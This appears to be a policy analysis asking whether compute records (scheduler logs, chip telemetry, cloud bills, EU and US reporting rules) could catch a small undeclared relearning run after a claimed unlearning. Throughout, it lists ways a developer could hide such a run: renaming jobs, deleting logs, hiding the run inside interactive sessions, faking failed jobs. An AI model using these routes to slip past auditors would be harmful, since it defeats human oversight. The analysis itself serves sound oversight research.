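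The IAEA glossary of safeguards terms describes the same statistical test, usually with the alarm set at two or three standard errors, and gives 1% as an example of a suitable false-alarm rate. For the example cluster, that stricter rate would raise the smallest run the auditor could reliably catch from 7.1 to 8.6 million GPU-hours. The glossary uses the term "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for) for cases where the operator removes some material, keeps otherwise truthful records, and relies on measurement uncertainty to mask the loss. A developer that leaves a relearning run off its list and lets the hours pass as inefficiency would be doing the same thing.

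The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb. In *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) considered a plant that takes in 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, with a measurement error of 1%. At a 95% detection probability and a 5% false alarm rate, the smallest loss the balance could be expected to reveal was 246 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs. That is again 3.3 times the standard error, which is about 75 kg here.

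Japan's Rokkasho plant has this capacity. *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty* (Johnson, 2009) put its yearly throughput at about 8,000 kg of plutonium, so a 1% error is 80 kg. By the detection formula, a loss of 8 kg would raise the probability of an alarm from 5% to only about 6%. Johnson, who had led the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho, acknowledged in 2006 that even an error of 0.7% or 0.8% would be far too large, according to Kuperman and colleagues. The 8 kg, enough for one bomb, is a thousandth of the plutonium that passes through the plant in a year. The example run's share of the example cluster's compute is about 57,000 times smaller than that.

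Large losses do show up, though sometimes late. In 2005, staff at the British THORP reprocessing plant discovered that a pipe had leaked dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium into the building. According to Kuperman and colleagues, the first warning came from the plant's material accountants, after several safety detectors had malfunctioned. That warning came about eight months after the leak began, and staff took another month to find it. The IAEA's standard is to detect an abrupt loss of 8 kg within a month.

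Inspectors therefore use other checks alongside the balance. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes those added at Rokkasho and at the older Japanese plant at Tokai. Before the cells at Rokkasho closed, inspectors checked the pipework against the design and recorded its layout with a laser scanner so they could look for changes later. They selected nearly 100 of the plant's hundreds of vessels as important for safeguards and helped calibrate them. At Tokai, instruments tracked the level of solution in the main tanks so inspectors could check whether the plant was operating as declared. Kuperman and colleagues also list seals on tanks and cameras over the fuel ponds, but point out that a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps to cover them all.

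Inspectors can also draw up the balance more often. Less material passes through a plant in a week than in a year, so the same percentage error is fewer kilograms. Kuperman and colleagues report a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT that weekly inventories would reveal an abrupt loss of 8 kg. However, a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so operators have to rely on instruments that measure the material while the process is running. One such system at Rokkasho had an error of 6%.

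Most of these additions monitor places that plutonium would have to pass through. They have no direct equivalent for a fine-tuning run, which uses the same chips as permitted work and removes nothing from the building. An auditor looking for equivalents would have to monitor the jobs on the cluster or the model's weights.

### Would better instruments close the gap?

The nuclear record gives some idea of how fast measurement improves. *Volume Measurement System for Plutonium Nitrate Solution and its Uncertainty* (Hosoma, 2010) reports fifteen years of work on measuring the volume of solution in one kind of tank. The work achieved a systematic error below 0.1% and a random error of 0.15%, half the target in force at the time. But volume is only one of the quantities in a balance. Kuperman and colleagues found that the IAEA's expected error for reprocessing plants as a whole was 1% in both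 1990 and 2001. If an auditor could reduce the error for the entire example cluster to 0.1%, the smallest run they could reliably detect from the balance would be about 710,000 GPU-hours.

Computer hardware has an advantage over plutonium here because meters can automatically take enormous numbers of readings, and random errors partly cancel when the auditor adds the readings together. If each reading has an independent random error of 1%, the relative error of a total of n equal readings is 1%/√n. One reading per chip per hour gives 216 million readings for the example cluster, so the total has a relative error of 7 × 10⁻⁷. The smallest run the auditor could reliably catch would then be about 480 GPU-hours, which is 127 times the example run. Under the same assumption, catching the example run would take four or five readings per second from every chip.

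It would be right only if the errors were independent. The IAEA glossary distinguishes random error from systematic error, which stays the same from one measurement to the next, so repeating the measurement does not reduce it. Ehinger and Johnson give an example from Rokkasho's input tank, where the plant makes its first accurate measurement of the dissolved fuel. Engineers had fitted sheaths around the tubes that measured pressure, and air collected under the sheaths and distorted the readings. Extra readings would not have corrected this, and the operator had to cut the sheaths away at great cost. Power meters that share a design or a calibration standard will share errors too. If all the meters on the example cluster read high by one part in a million, the total is too high by 216 GPU-hours, or 57 example runs, however often the auditor takes readings.

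Even if flawless meters measured how long the chips worked, the auditor would still have to calculate how long the declared runs should have taken and subtract that. This calculation depends on events that nobody can predict closely. Hardware failures interrupted Llama 3's training about every three hours, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this lowered its MFU by 1%. On the example cluster, pausing all the chips for 0.14 seconds uses as much chip time as the whole example run.

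The auditor could avoid that calculation by recording what each chip did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing every AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can read the data and instructions going in and out. The second processor would certify facts about the chip's work, and software could combine these into a statement about a whole model, for example that its training took less than a given number of FLOP. Such a device could in principle register a four-GPU-hour run as easily as a four-million-GPU-hour one, because the measurement would not depend on a small difference between two large estimates. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but say that several technical problems remain and that early versions may have to compromise on security. In nuclear accounting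 terms, their proposal would replace measuring bulk material with counting items.

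## What cluster utilization records show

Large clusters already keep a log of jobs, the units of work that users submit. A program called a scheduler assigns chips to each job and adds an entry to the log. Separate monitoring software takes regular readings from the chips, known as telemetry. A fine-tuning run submitted as its own job appears in a complete scheduler log even if it uses very little compute, so measurement error cannot hide it. But the entry does not show which model the job used or what it did to that model, and a busy cluster's log contains many similar entries.

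### The scheduler's log

SAKURAONE, the 800-GPU cluster that Konishi and colleagues describe, uses Slurm, a free scheduler maintained by SchedMD. SchedMD's manual for *sacct*, the command that displays Slurm's records, lists more than a hundred fields, including the user, the job's name, the servers and chips it received, its start and end times, how it ended, and the command that submitted it. Slurm records elapsed time to the second, so an auditor could multiply the example run's eight chips by 28 minutes and 26 seconds to get 3.8 GPU-hours without assuming anything about utilization.

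Suppose the log contains these two entries:

| Job name | User | Servers | GPUs | Elapsed time | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bio-eval-17 | u204 | 1 | 8 | 00:28:26 | Completed |
| bio-eval-18 | u204 | 1 | 8 | 00:28:31 | Completed |

A job that tests a model on biology questions and a job that trains a model to answer them could have identical entries in a cluster's utilization records.

In *OmniPilot*, Balamurugan and Bush (2026) collected Slurm records of 500,000 jobs to advise users of Harvard's Kempner cluster on which chips to choose for running language models. The records were good enough to estimate how often different set-ups launched successfully. They could not support predictions of speed across the cluster, because they showed how each job had used its chips but did not identify the work.

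Slurm can also store the scripts users submit, if the administrator enables this. A script may name the model and the training data, which would greatly help an auditor. But it may only start another program, whose contents Slurm does not store.

Some runs have no entry of their own in the log. Slurm makes one entry for each job and further entries for the steps that a user launches through Slurm. If a user reserves a server and starts several programs on it directly, those programs all share one entry. Such sessions are common. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of a large cluster at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that development tasks ran longer than any other kind because developers keep interactive coding sessions open. A developer could run a half-hour fine-tune inside one of these sessions without creating a new entry.

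A job can also hold chips without using them. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, analysed 40 million records that Alibaba released from the same cluster. In 52.7% of them, the job received its chips but never became ready to compute. A developer that declares an unlearning run it never carried out could therefore reserve eight chips for half an hour, leave them idle, and point to a genuine log entry of the right size.

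Slurm keeps job records indefinitely by default, according to SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf*, the manual for its database settings. Amazon's managed version keeps them by default for as long as the cluster exists, according to AWS's *defaultPurgeTimeInDays*. But an administrator can set Slurm to delete individual records after a given number of months, days or even hours. Slurm does not archive deleted records unless the administrator turns archiving on, though it keeps aggregate usage figures for longer. An auditor who arrived after such a deletion would have only usage totals, which a small run barely changes.

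Stored scripts are more likely to be deleted for ordinary reasons, because they take up a lot of space. In a 2025 support request, *Plans to introduce purging parameters for the database job_script_table?*, a Slurm user named Ole passed on reports from other sites that upgrading a database full of scripts can take many hours. Slurm 26.05 added settings for deleting scripts separately from job records, as Ole noted in *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05*. An auditor who wants the scripts would therefore need to require in advance that they be kept.

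### Chip telemetry

Telemetry comes from small programs on each server that regularly collect readings from the chips' drivers and send them to a database. Typical readings include power draw, memory use, temperature and utilization.

"GPU utilization" here usually means the share of time in which the chip was running any program. It can be far higher than MFU. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), a study of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's Acme data centre, reports median GPU utilization of 97% and 99% in its two clusters. A more precise measure, the share of the chip's processing units that were active, had a median of about 40%. An auditor therefore cannot even determine how much computation took place from a reading of 100%.

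The interval between readings varies widely between operators. SAKURAONE and Kempner took readings every 60 seconds, Alibaba every 20 and Acme every 15. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) reports one reading per second from 756 GPUs in an academic cluster over 31 days. The table applies these intervals to the fastest LoRA benchmark on 512 GB300 chips (24 seconds), the fastest on SAKURAONE (76 seconds) and the example run.

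| Interval between readings | Readings per chip, 24-second run | 76-second run | Example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 | 28 or 29 |
| 20 seconds | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 85 or 86 |
| 15 seconds | 1 or 2 | 5 or 6 | 113 or 114 |
| 1 second | 24 | 75 or 76 | about 1,706 |

With readings a minute apart, a chip has a 60% chance of completing the 24-second run between two readings. In the 76-second run, about three quarters of the chips give one reading and the rest give two. These readings could show that hundreds of chips were busy at the same moment, but one or two readings per chip show very little about how the work progressed.

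Some instruments keep a running total, so the interval between readings matters less. Konishi and colleagues measured network traffic this way, subtracting one byte count from the next. The count includes a short run's traffic even if the run starts and ends between two readings, but it also includes everything else that passed through the same port in that minute. Slurm can likewise record the total energy a job consumed, although SchedMD warns that the figure is accurate only if no other job was using the same servers.

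Clusters can record much finer detail. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a monitoring system for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs that records the start and duration of every kernel, a small program that a chip runs as one step of training. The system collects this data from inside each training process, condenses it into summaries of a few kilobytes for quick analysis, and stores the full traces separately. Engineers built it to find slow or faulty hardware. It is less suited to audits, because a developer could leave the recording software out of a run it wanted to hide.

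Operators have a reason to delete telemetry much sooner than job records, because there is so much of it. On the example cluster, one reading per chip per minute produces 13 billion readings in 90 days for each quantity measured, and one per second produces 778 billion. Prometheus, the monitoring database that Acme used for some of its readings, deletes data after 15 days by default. Operators can also keep averages and discard the original readings. A 24-second run at full utilization raises a chip's hourly average by only 0.7 percentage points.

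### The jobs a small run resembles

SAKURAONE is a useful test case because a single project, which was developing a Japanese medical language model, had the whole cluster to itself. Between December 2024 and March 2025, its researchers continued pretraining two open models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them to translate health records into standard codes. Each server, or node, has eight H100s.

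| Job size | Share of jobs | Share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 node | 76.9% | 1.8% |
| 2–4 nodes | 9.5% | 2.8% |
| 5–16 nodes | 10.3% | 22.1% |
| 17 nodes or more | 3.3% | 73.3% |

GPU time, like GPU-hours, includes time when a job's chips were idle. The example run uses a single node, so it would belong to the group with the most jobs. That group's share of GPU time is small, but if the example cluster were fully occupied with the same mix of jobs, 1.8% of its GPU time would be 3.9 million GPU-hours, enough for about a million example runs.

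The example run's length does not distinguish it from other jobs either. Most jobs on SAKURAONE finished within tens of minutes. Konishi and colleagues associate the small jobs with preparing datasets, evaluating models and preprocessing, all of which developers have to do repeatedly.

A job's recorded end state is also a poor guide to whether the job mattered. Cancelled jobs accounted for 73.5% of GPU time on SAKURAONE. Konishi and colleagues explain that researchers often cannot predict how many training steps they will need, so they set a high maximum and cancel the job when the model stops improving. A cancelled job may therefore have produced the model its owner wanted.

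Failed jobs made up 16.9% of all jobs but only 0.3% of GPU time, which suggests that most of them crashed soon after starting. At that share, an auditor who ignored failed jobs on the example cluster would leave about 650,000 GPU-hours unchecked, enough for 170,000 example runs. Slurm marks a job as failed when, for example, the job's program returns an error code. The developer writes that program and could make it save a set of relearned weights and then return an error code.

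Acme's older records, from March to August 2023, show the same imbalance on a larger scale. They cover two clusters with 4,704 Nvidia A100s in total. The median job lasted two minutes. In the newer cluster, Kalos, evaluations were 92.9% of jobs but used 0.8% of GPU time, while pretraining was 3.2% of jobs and used 94.0% of GPU time.

Two minutes is long enough for a relearning run. Scaled up to a 70-billion-parameter model, Ataee and Triantafillou's recipe would need about 33 seconds of computation on eight H100s at 40% MFU, plus the time to load the model. The pattern of chip activity can be similar to that of an evaluation. In one evaluation profiled in the Acme study, a job that tested a seven-billion-parameter model on coding spent over a minute loading the model and preparing the data. The chip then generated answers, and was idle for the last 42 seconds while other hardware checked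 them. A relearning job would also load a model, compute for a short time and finish with little chip activity while it saved the result.

Other large clusters have a similar distribution. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) reports that jobs with at least 256 GPUs used more than 66% of GPU time in one of Meta's research clusters and 52% in another, even though many jobs used a single GPU.

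Alibaba's trace is newer and much larger, covering 155,410 GPUs and 14 million jobs over six months of 2025. The median job lasted five hours, which Li and colleagues attribute to continuously running services and large-scale training. But in the execution records that Zhang and Liao analysed, where each entry is one execution of a job, the median duration was 0.42 hours, or 25 minutes. Over 99% of the entries requested eight accelerators or fewer. An eight-chip fine-tune lasting 28 minutes would not be unusual among these entries.

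The trace also leaves out the pretraining of Alibaba's largest models, which typically runs on dedicated clusters. A cluster reserved for pretraining would probably have fewer small jobs and a shorter log. In 90 days, the example cluster would log about 400,000 GPU jobs at the jobs-per-chip rate of Acme's Kalos cluster, about 4.4 million at Alibaba's rate, and 14 million at the rate of Acme's other cluster, Seren.

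### Utilization as a clue

An auditor could try to narrow down these entries by checking each job's chip utilization. On SAKURAONE, median utilization was 23.4% for one-node jobs and 17.7% for two-node jobs, compared with 98.4% for jobs on 17 to 32 nodes. The one-node jobs spent 69.2% of their GPU time below 20% utilization. An efficient fine-tune keeps its chips busy most of the time, so the example run might well stand out among the other one-node jobs.

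This clue is easy to lose because a job's average utilization includes the time it spends waiting. If a relearning run keeps a chip fully busy for 30 seconds but holds it for 128 seconds, its average is 23.4%, the same as SAKURAONE's median. Loading a large model could account for the other 98 seconds, even if the developer isn't trying to hide anything. A developer that wanted a lower average could let the job wait before releasing the chips.

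Balamurugan and Bush measured how much waiting time can distort an average by comparing figures for whole jobs with figures for only the period in which a model was answering requests. Counting only that period raised the share of active processing units from 21% to 51%, and power draw from 132 to 189 watts. They also tried to predict the activity readings from each job's settings, but their predictions were off by 96% to 100% on average. They blame the readings' 60-second interval for these errors and use the readings only for diagnosis.

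Average utilization over the whole cluster is no help either, because the example run is far too small to change it noticeably.

### Who controls the records

Researchers who study these clusters sort jobs into types based largely on what users wrote. The Acme study used job names and the division that submitted each job, and left some jobs unclassified. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* applied keyword rules to similar information. Its later analysis concentrates on long jobs and leaves out debugging, which suits a study of energy use but would exclude many of the jobs an auditor needs to examine. At Alibaba, users supplied the job and model types themselves. Li and colleagues' "training" category covers both fine-tuning and training from scratch, so even an accurate label may not separate the two.

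The users in these studies had little reason to mislead anyone, but a developer hiding a relearning run has a clear reason and usually operates the scheduler too. Slurm accepts any job name the user chooses. It also has a field for grouping work, which SchedMD describes as an "arbitrary string", and an optional comment that the developer can change after the job has finished. By default, only the system's most privileged account can open Slurm's log file, so the developer's own administrators control access to it.

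Comparing the scheduler's log with the chip telemetry can expose some tampering. If someone deletes a job's entry but leaves the telemetry alone, the auditor will find chips that were busy when the log lists no job on them. To guard against later changes, the auditor could require the developer to send a copy of each record as soon as the scheduler writes it. Neither measure exposes a job that had a false name from the start. The comparison also assumes that the telemetry is genuine, but the developer normally runs the telemetry software too.

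The auditor could also ask for the code and output of each job. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) collected both, along with hardware readings, for 500 language-model training jobs on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. Such material could identify the model and the training data directly. It would also reveal much of what a developer considers secret, and the auditor would still have to verify that the code provided was the code that ran, which would take a great deal of work for a log with millions of entries.

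A developer that rents its chips has less control over the evidence, because the cloud company keeps its own records of what it supplied.

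## What cloud bills show

A cloud company has to measure what it supplies to charge for it. A typical bill lists the type and number of machines, how long the customer had them, and the price. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, customers would find these figures very difficult or impossible to alter, which makes them better evidence than a scheduler log that the developer controls. But the figures show only the allocation of chips, not how many operations the chips performed or what the work was for. Cloud companies also do not normally collect a customer's code, training data or settings.

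No major cloud company publishes its exact procedures for measuring and invoicing usage. An auditor would need the company's help to find out, for instance, whether an invoice lists each rental separately or adds up a month's hours for each type of machine.

### How the example run would appear

The example run uses eight H100s for 28 minutes and 26 seconds. How much it adds to a cloud bill depends on how the developer gets the chips.

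| Source of the chips | What the example run adds to the bill |
|---|---|
| Rented on demand, billed by the second | 3.8 GPU-hours |
| Rented on demand, billed by the hour | 8 GPU-hours |
| Reserved for a year | Nothing |
| Managed fine-tuning service | About 19 million training tokens, with the name of the model |
| Owned by the developer | There is no bill |

Cloud companies bill on-demand machines at intervals ranging from seconds to hours. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the example run would cost about $11 if billed by the second and $24 if billed by the hour. On an itemized invoice, the auditor could see that the developer rented an eight-chip server for half an hour on a particular day. The run would be visible despite its small size, as in a scheduler log, but half an hour of testing a model would produce an identical entry.

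Per-second billing shows exactly when a server rental started and ended, but not what the server did in between. A full day is long enough for 50 example runs. Even an hour is just long enough for two, so a developer could declare one run and carry out a second, undeclared run at no extra charge.

Large developers often buy capacity well in advance. DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal* mentions a first deal of the same size, which the two companies signed in August 2026. A customer with reserved chips pays the same whether or not it uses them, so an extra fine-tuning run doesn't change the bill. One eight-chip server reserved for a year provides 70,080 GPU-hours, enough for about 18,000 example runs, and could appear as a single line on an invoice.

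Bills for reserved capacity can still help establish how many chips the developer had. If the example cluster were rented, the bills could confirm its 216 million GPU-hours almost exactly, but the error in the declared side of the compute balance would remain.

Cloud companies also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and sometimes charge for it. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so copying it to a newly rented cluster could leave a noticeable trace. A developer that trained the model itself can fine-tune it on the same cluster without making that copy.

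With a managed fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples and chooses a model, and the provider runs the training. Many of these services charge by the token, so their bills show that training took place, which model it started from and how much text it used. Even the relearning recipe of 250,000 tokens would have its own entry. An auditor could also ask to read the training examples if the provider has kept them.

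This is much more informative than a bill for chips, but a developer that wants to hide its work can easily use its own cluster instead. Most managed services would probably also fall outside the monitoring scheme in *Governing Through the Cloud*. The scheme covers companies that let customers decide how to use the hardware and excludes those that only offer access to ready-made models, though similar measures could help there too, according to the paper.

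A developer that owns its chips has no cloud bill. *Governing Through the Cloud* would apply the same duties to companies that supply computing power to themselves, so that a developer could not escape them by calling its use internal. But the developer would then keep its own records, and the auditor would lose the main advantage of a bill, which is that another company produced it. An electricity bill does come from another company, but the example run would use too little electricity to stand out on it. At 700 watts per chip, the eight H100s would use at most 2.7 kilowatt-hours.

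### Cloud companies as monitors

The idea that cloud companies should monitor AI development grew out of concern about the largest models. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the US government require cloud companies to verify who their customers are, much as banks do. *Governing Through the Cloud* expanded this into four roles for cloud companies: protecting models from theft, keeping records of usage, checking what customers told them, and cutting off customers who broke the rules.

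The checks would start with a list of hardware set-ups that could train a frontier model efficiently. A customer who wanted to rent one would have to prove its identity and declare its planned use. The cloud company would compare the declaration with its own measurements and investigate any mismatch. A customer renting one eight-chip server would not go through these checks. A frontier developer would have to declare the intended use of the whole set-up and any sufficiently large job on it, but the example run would be too small to need its own declaration.

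According to the study, record keeping is highly feasible because cloud companies already do it, but verifying which model a customer used or what data it was trained on is not currently possible without looking at the customer's code or data. An auditor would need to know the model and the training data to check a claim about unlearning.

Thresholds based on total training compute have a related weakness. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that OpenAI's o1 substantially outperformed GPT-4o on difficult science and mathematics questions after a small amount of training in reasoning. Spending the same compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference. A single total counts compute from both kinds of training equally, so it is a poor guide to how much a late, short run has changed a model. Erben and colleagues accept that the link between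 pretraining compute and ability has weakened. They recommend thresholds mainly to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny.

### Why splitting a large run is easier to detect

A developer could try to stay below a threshold by dividing a large training run into smaller jobs. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) calls this compute structuring, after the practice of breaking up bank transfers to avoid reporting rules. The developer might run the jobs one after another, passing the partly trained weights from each job to the next, or run them at the same time under several accounts. It might also disguise training as another workload, such as a weather simulation.

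Their method begins by sorting each job using three measurements:

- the total number of operations
- the number of operations per second
- the speed of the connections between servers

A job counts as training if it exceeds all three thresholds or if the customer declares it to be training. Otherwise, a job that exceeds one or two thresholds is "potentially training", and one that exceeds none is "non-training". For a legal reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a single-job threshold of 10²⁴, to allow for runs split into pieces.

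The method then adds together a customer's suspicious jobs if they follow one another, or if they run at the same time and exchange enough data to be parts of one training run. If their combined total or speed is too high, the customer is due for inspection.

Suppose a developer splits a run of 10²⁶ operations into 50 equal jobs. Each takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is well below the reporting threshold but above the threshold for a single job, and together they still total 10²⁶. Using smaller jobs doesn't necessarily help, because the developer still has to finish in a reasonable time. Seferis and Fist want the speed threshold low enough that anyone staying below it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model. Completing 10²⁶ operations in three years takes about 10¹⁸ operations per second, or the peak speed of more than 1,000 H100s. Disguising the run with fake activity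 doesn't help either, because the training still needs the same number of operations.

None of this detects a run that was small to begin with. The example run takes about 5.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, so a developer would have to repeat it 185,000 times to reach even the threshold for a single job. Its eight chips fall far below the speed threshold, and they fit in one server, so the run needs no connection to others. The method would therefore label it "training" only if the developer declared it, and "non-training" otherwise. Spreading the run over several servers might make it "potentially training", but many ordinary jobs would get the same label.

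Adding up all of the customer's jobs doesn't reveal the run either. A frontier developer that has openly used 10²⁶ operations is already due for inspection, and another run like the example raises its total by one part in 18 million.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge a closely related gap. Removing the safety training from an open-weights model is cheap, and they would like it to cost about as much as training the model did. For a model that took as many GPU-hours to pretrain as Beam, the removal would have to use about 840,000 times as much chip time as the example run. They say cheap removal is mainly a problem for future open models, since current ones are arguably safe.

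The method is also unproven for large runs. Seferis and Fist reasoned through possible evasions but did not test the method on real cloud records. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training and that these companies will share customer information. They concede that the method would fail if developers could train parts of a frontier model separately, with almost no communication between the parts. Researchers have already cut communication by a factor of about 500, though only for models with up to a billion parameters. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns that spreading training over several clusters makes compute structuring more likely.

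### What the rules require cloud companies to check

Governments have so far focused more on who rents advanced chips than on what each job does. From 2009, the US Commerce Department held that its export rules did not cover selling computing capacity through the cloud, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows that exemption.

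The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the new rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Anyone exporting or transferring advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre supplying "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if a company's parent is headquartered in one of those countries. Data centres and chip exporters have to investigate their customers, including who owns them directly and indirectly. The only exception based on the purpose of the work is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

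Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several linked ones. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so it takes about 760 H100s to reach the threshold. The eight chips in the example run total about 1% of the threshold.

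The threshold applies to how much capacity a customer can use at once, regardless of how long the customer uses it. A Chinese company with access to 750 H100s would stay below the threshold, but in 90 days it would have enough chip time for more than 400,000 of the example runs. A developer headquartered and owned in the United States could rent all 100,000 chips in the example cluster without triggering this requirement.

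Another US chip rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, makes it a licence condition that the final recipient of the chips screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. The applicant must also list remote users who are in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or whose parent company has its headquarters there. An auditor could learn from such a list who had access to a cluster, but not which models they trained.

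The 2023 executive order, since revoked, came closer to monitoring what customers run. It called for US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a highly capable model. That requirement would still have excluded domestic customers and small fine-tuning runs.

Congress has also considered a broader law, the Remote Access Security Act. It would let BIS treat remote access to chips as an export, and cloud companies would then have to verify that their buyers and end users were either unrestricted or licensed, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie also says that leaving access unregulated helps the US government see what Chinese technology companies are doing. If the government sees only bills for reserved chips, it will learn how much capacity a company has but very little about its short runs.

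The Remote Access Security Act defines remote access as access through infrastructure services, which rent out computing resources for customers to use as they choose. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* warns that too narrow a definition could miss other ways of using chips remotely. A managed fine-tuning service might fall outside the Act's definition, even though its invoices can show which model was used and the amount of training text.

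## Matching the records to declared runs

Scheduler logs and cloud bills record which chips a developer had and when it used them. An auditor needs the developer's account of its work to find out what the chips were doing. Reconciliation means matching each entry to a use the developer has declared, then investigating any entry without a match. Under current EU rules and US commitments, an auditor has very little to match the records against.

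### What developers declare in the EU

The EU's AI Act classifies models partly by training compute, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the thresholds apply. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that its model will reach it. In the notification, the developer gives the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explains how it made the estimate.

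That rounding alone would hide any fine-tuning run. A figure of 2.3 × 10²⁵ covers values from 2.25 to 2.35 × 10²⁵, a range equal to the compute of 185,000 example runs. The European Commission also accepts an estimate if the developer judges it accurate to within 30%, partly because developers often have to estimate before training is complete. For the same model, 30% is 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than twice the compute used to pretrain Beam, or about 1.3 million example runs.

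An auditor could not identify undeclared runs by subtracting the notified figure from a cluster's total, because that figure leaves out much of what the cluster does. Developers don't have to count evaluations, exploratory research, failed experiments in generating training data, operations that chips repeat to save memory, or the training of a parent model used in distillation. If a developer unlearned something from one model and then distilled that model into a new one, the unlearning run would apparently not count toward the new model's total.

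A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original's compute, the European Commission instead uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models. Even the lower figure is about 6,200 times the compute of the example run.

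The Commission presents the one-third test as an indicator of whether a modification has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It accepts that few modifications may currently pass. The test is a poor indicator for relearning, because no plausible compute threshold for modifications would cover a run as small as Ataee and Triantafillou's 250,000-token recipe.

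The test does not apply to a developer that retrains its own model. The European Commission treats everything the original developer does to a model after the start of its large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a later fine-tune does not create a new model that requires notification. The developer must still keep technical documentation up to date, including a description of the training process, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. This documentation is more useful to an auditor than the compute figure because it can include runs of any size. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless the model poses systemic risk.

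### Whether an unlearning run counts

It is unclear whether the AI Act counts unlearning runs toward cumulative training compute. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble describes the total as including compute for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, generating training data and fine-tuning. An unlearning run is meant to remove a capability, so a developer could argue that it doesn't count.

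Under the European Commission's broader rule, developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, in particular "any compute directly contributing to parameter updates". Gradient ascent updates the parameters as ordinary training does, so it seems to count whatever its purpose. Many unlearning runs also train on retained text to preserve the model's other abilities, which brings them closer to the recital's wording too. It is less clear whether pruning counts, because it changes the weights but uses computation only to identify which ones to set to zero.

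The more natural reading is that an unlearning run counts if it trains the model. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The guidelines also mention unlearning when they discuss models released before August 2, 2025. Developers do not have to retrain these models or make them unlearn material where that is impossible for past actions or too burdensome, but they must disclose and justify this in their copyright policy and their summary of the training data.

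A relearning run is intended to enhance capabilities, so its compute would count under either reading if the run took place before deployment. The recital doesn't clearly cover runs after deployment, although the Commission tells developers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's life.

Whether the rules cover an unlearning run makes no practical difference to the reported number, because the example run would add one part in 1.9 million to a total of 10²⁵ FLOP. It does matter for the documentation, since a developer that believes its run falls outside the rules may also leave it out of the documentation.

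Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So it could ask a particular developer for a list of training runs, but the guidelines describe no standing register of runs that the Commission could compare with a cluster's records.

### The auditors in the US accord

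Six companies, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns xAI), signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it describes four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including biosecurity and chemical risks
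- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports

The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for the controls in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

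Under the accord, the auditor judges whether a company's controls work. The published commitments do not mention a list of training runs or access to compute records. A claim to have removed hazardous biology could well come up in such an audit, but a company might meet its commitments by showing that it tests each model for dangerous knowledge before release. The contract would determine whether the auditor could also ask what happened to the model after the test.

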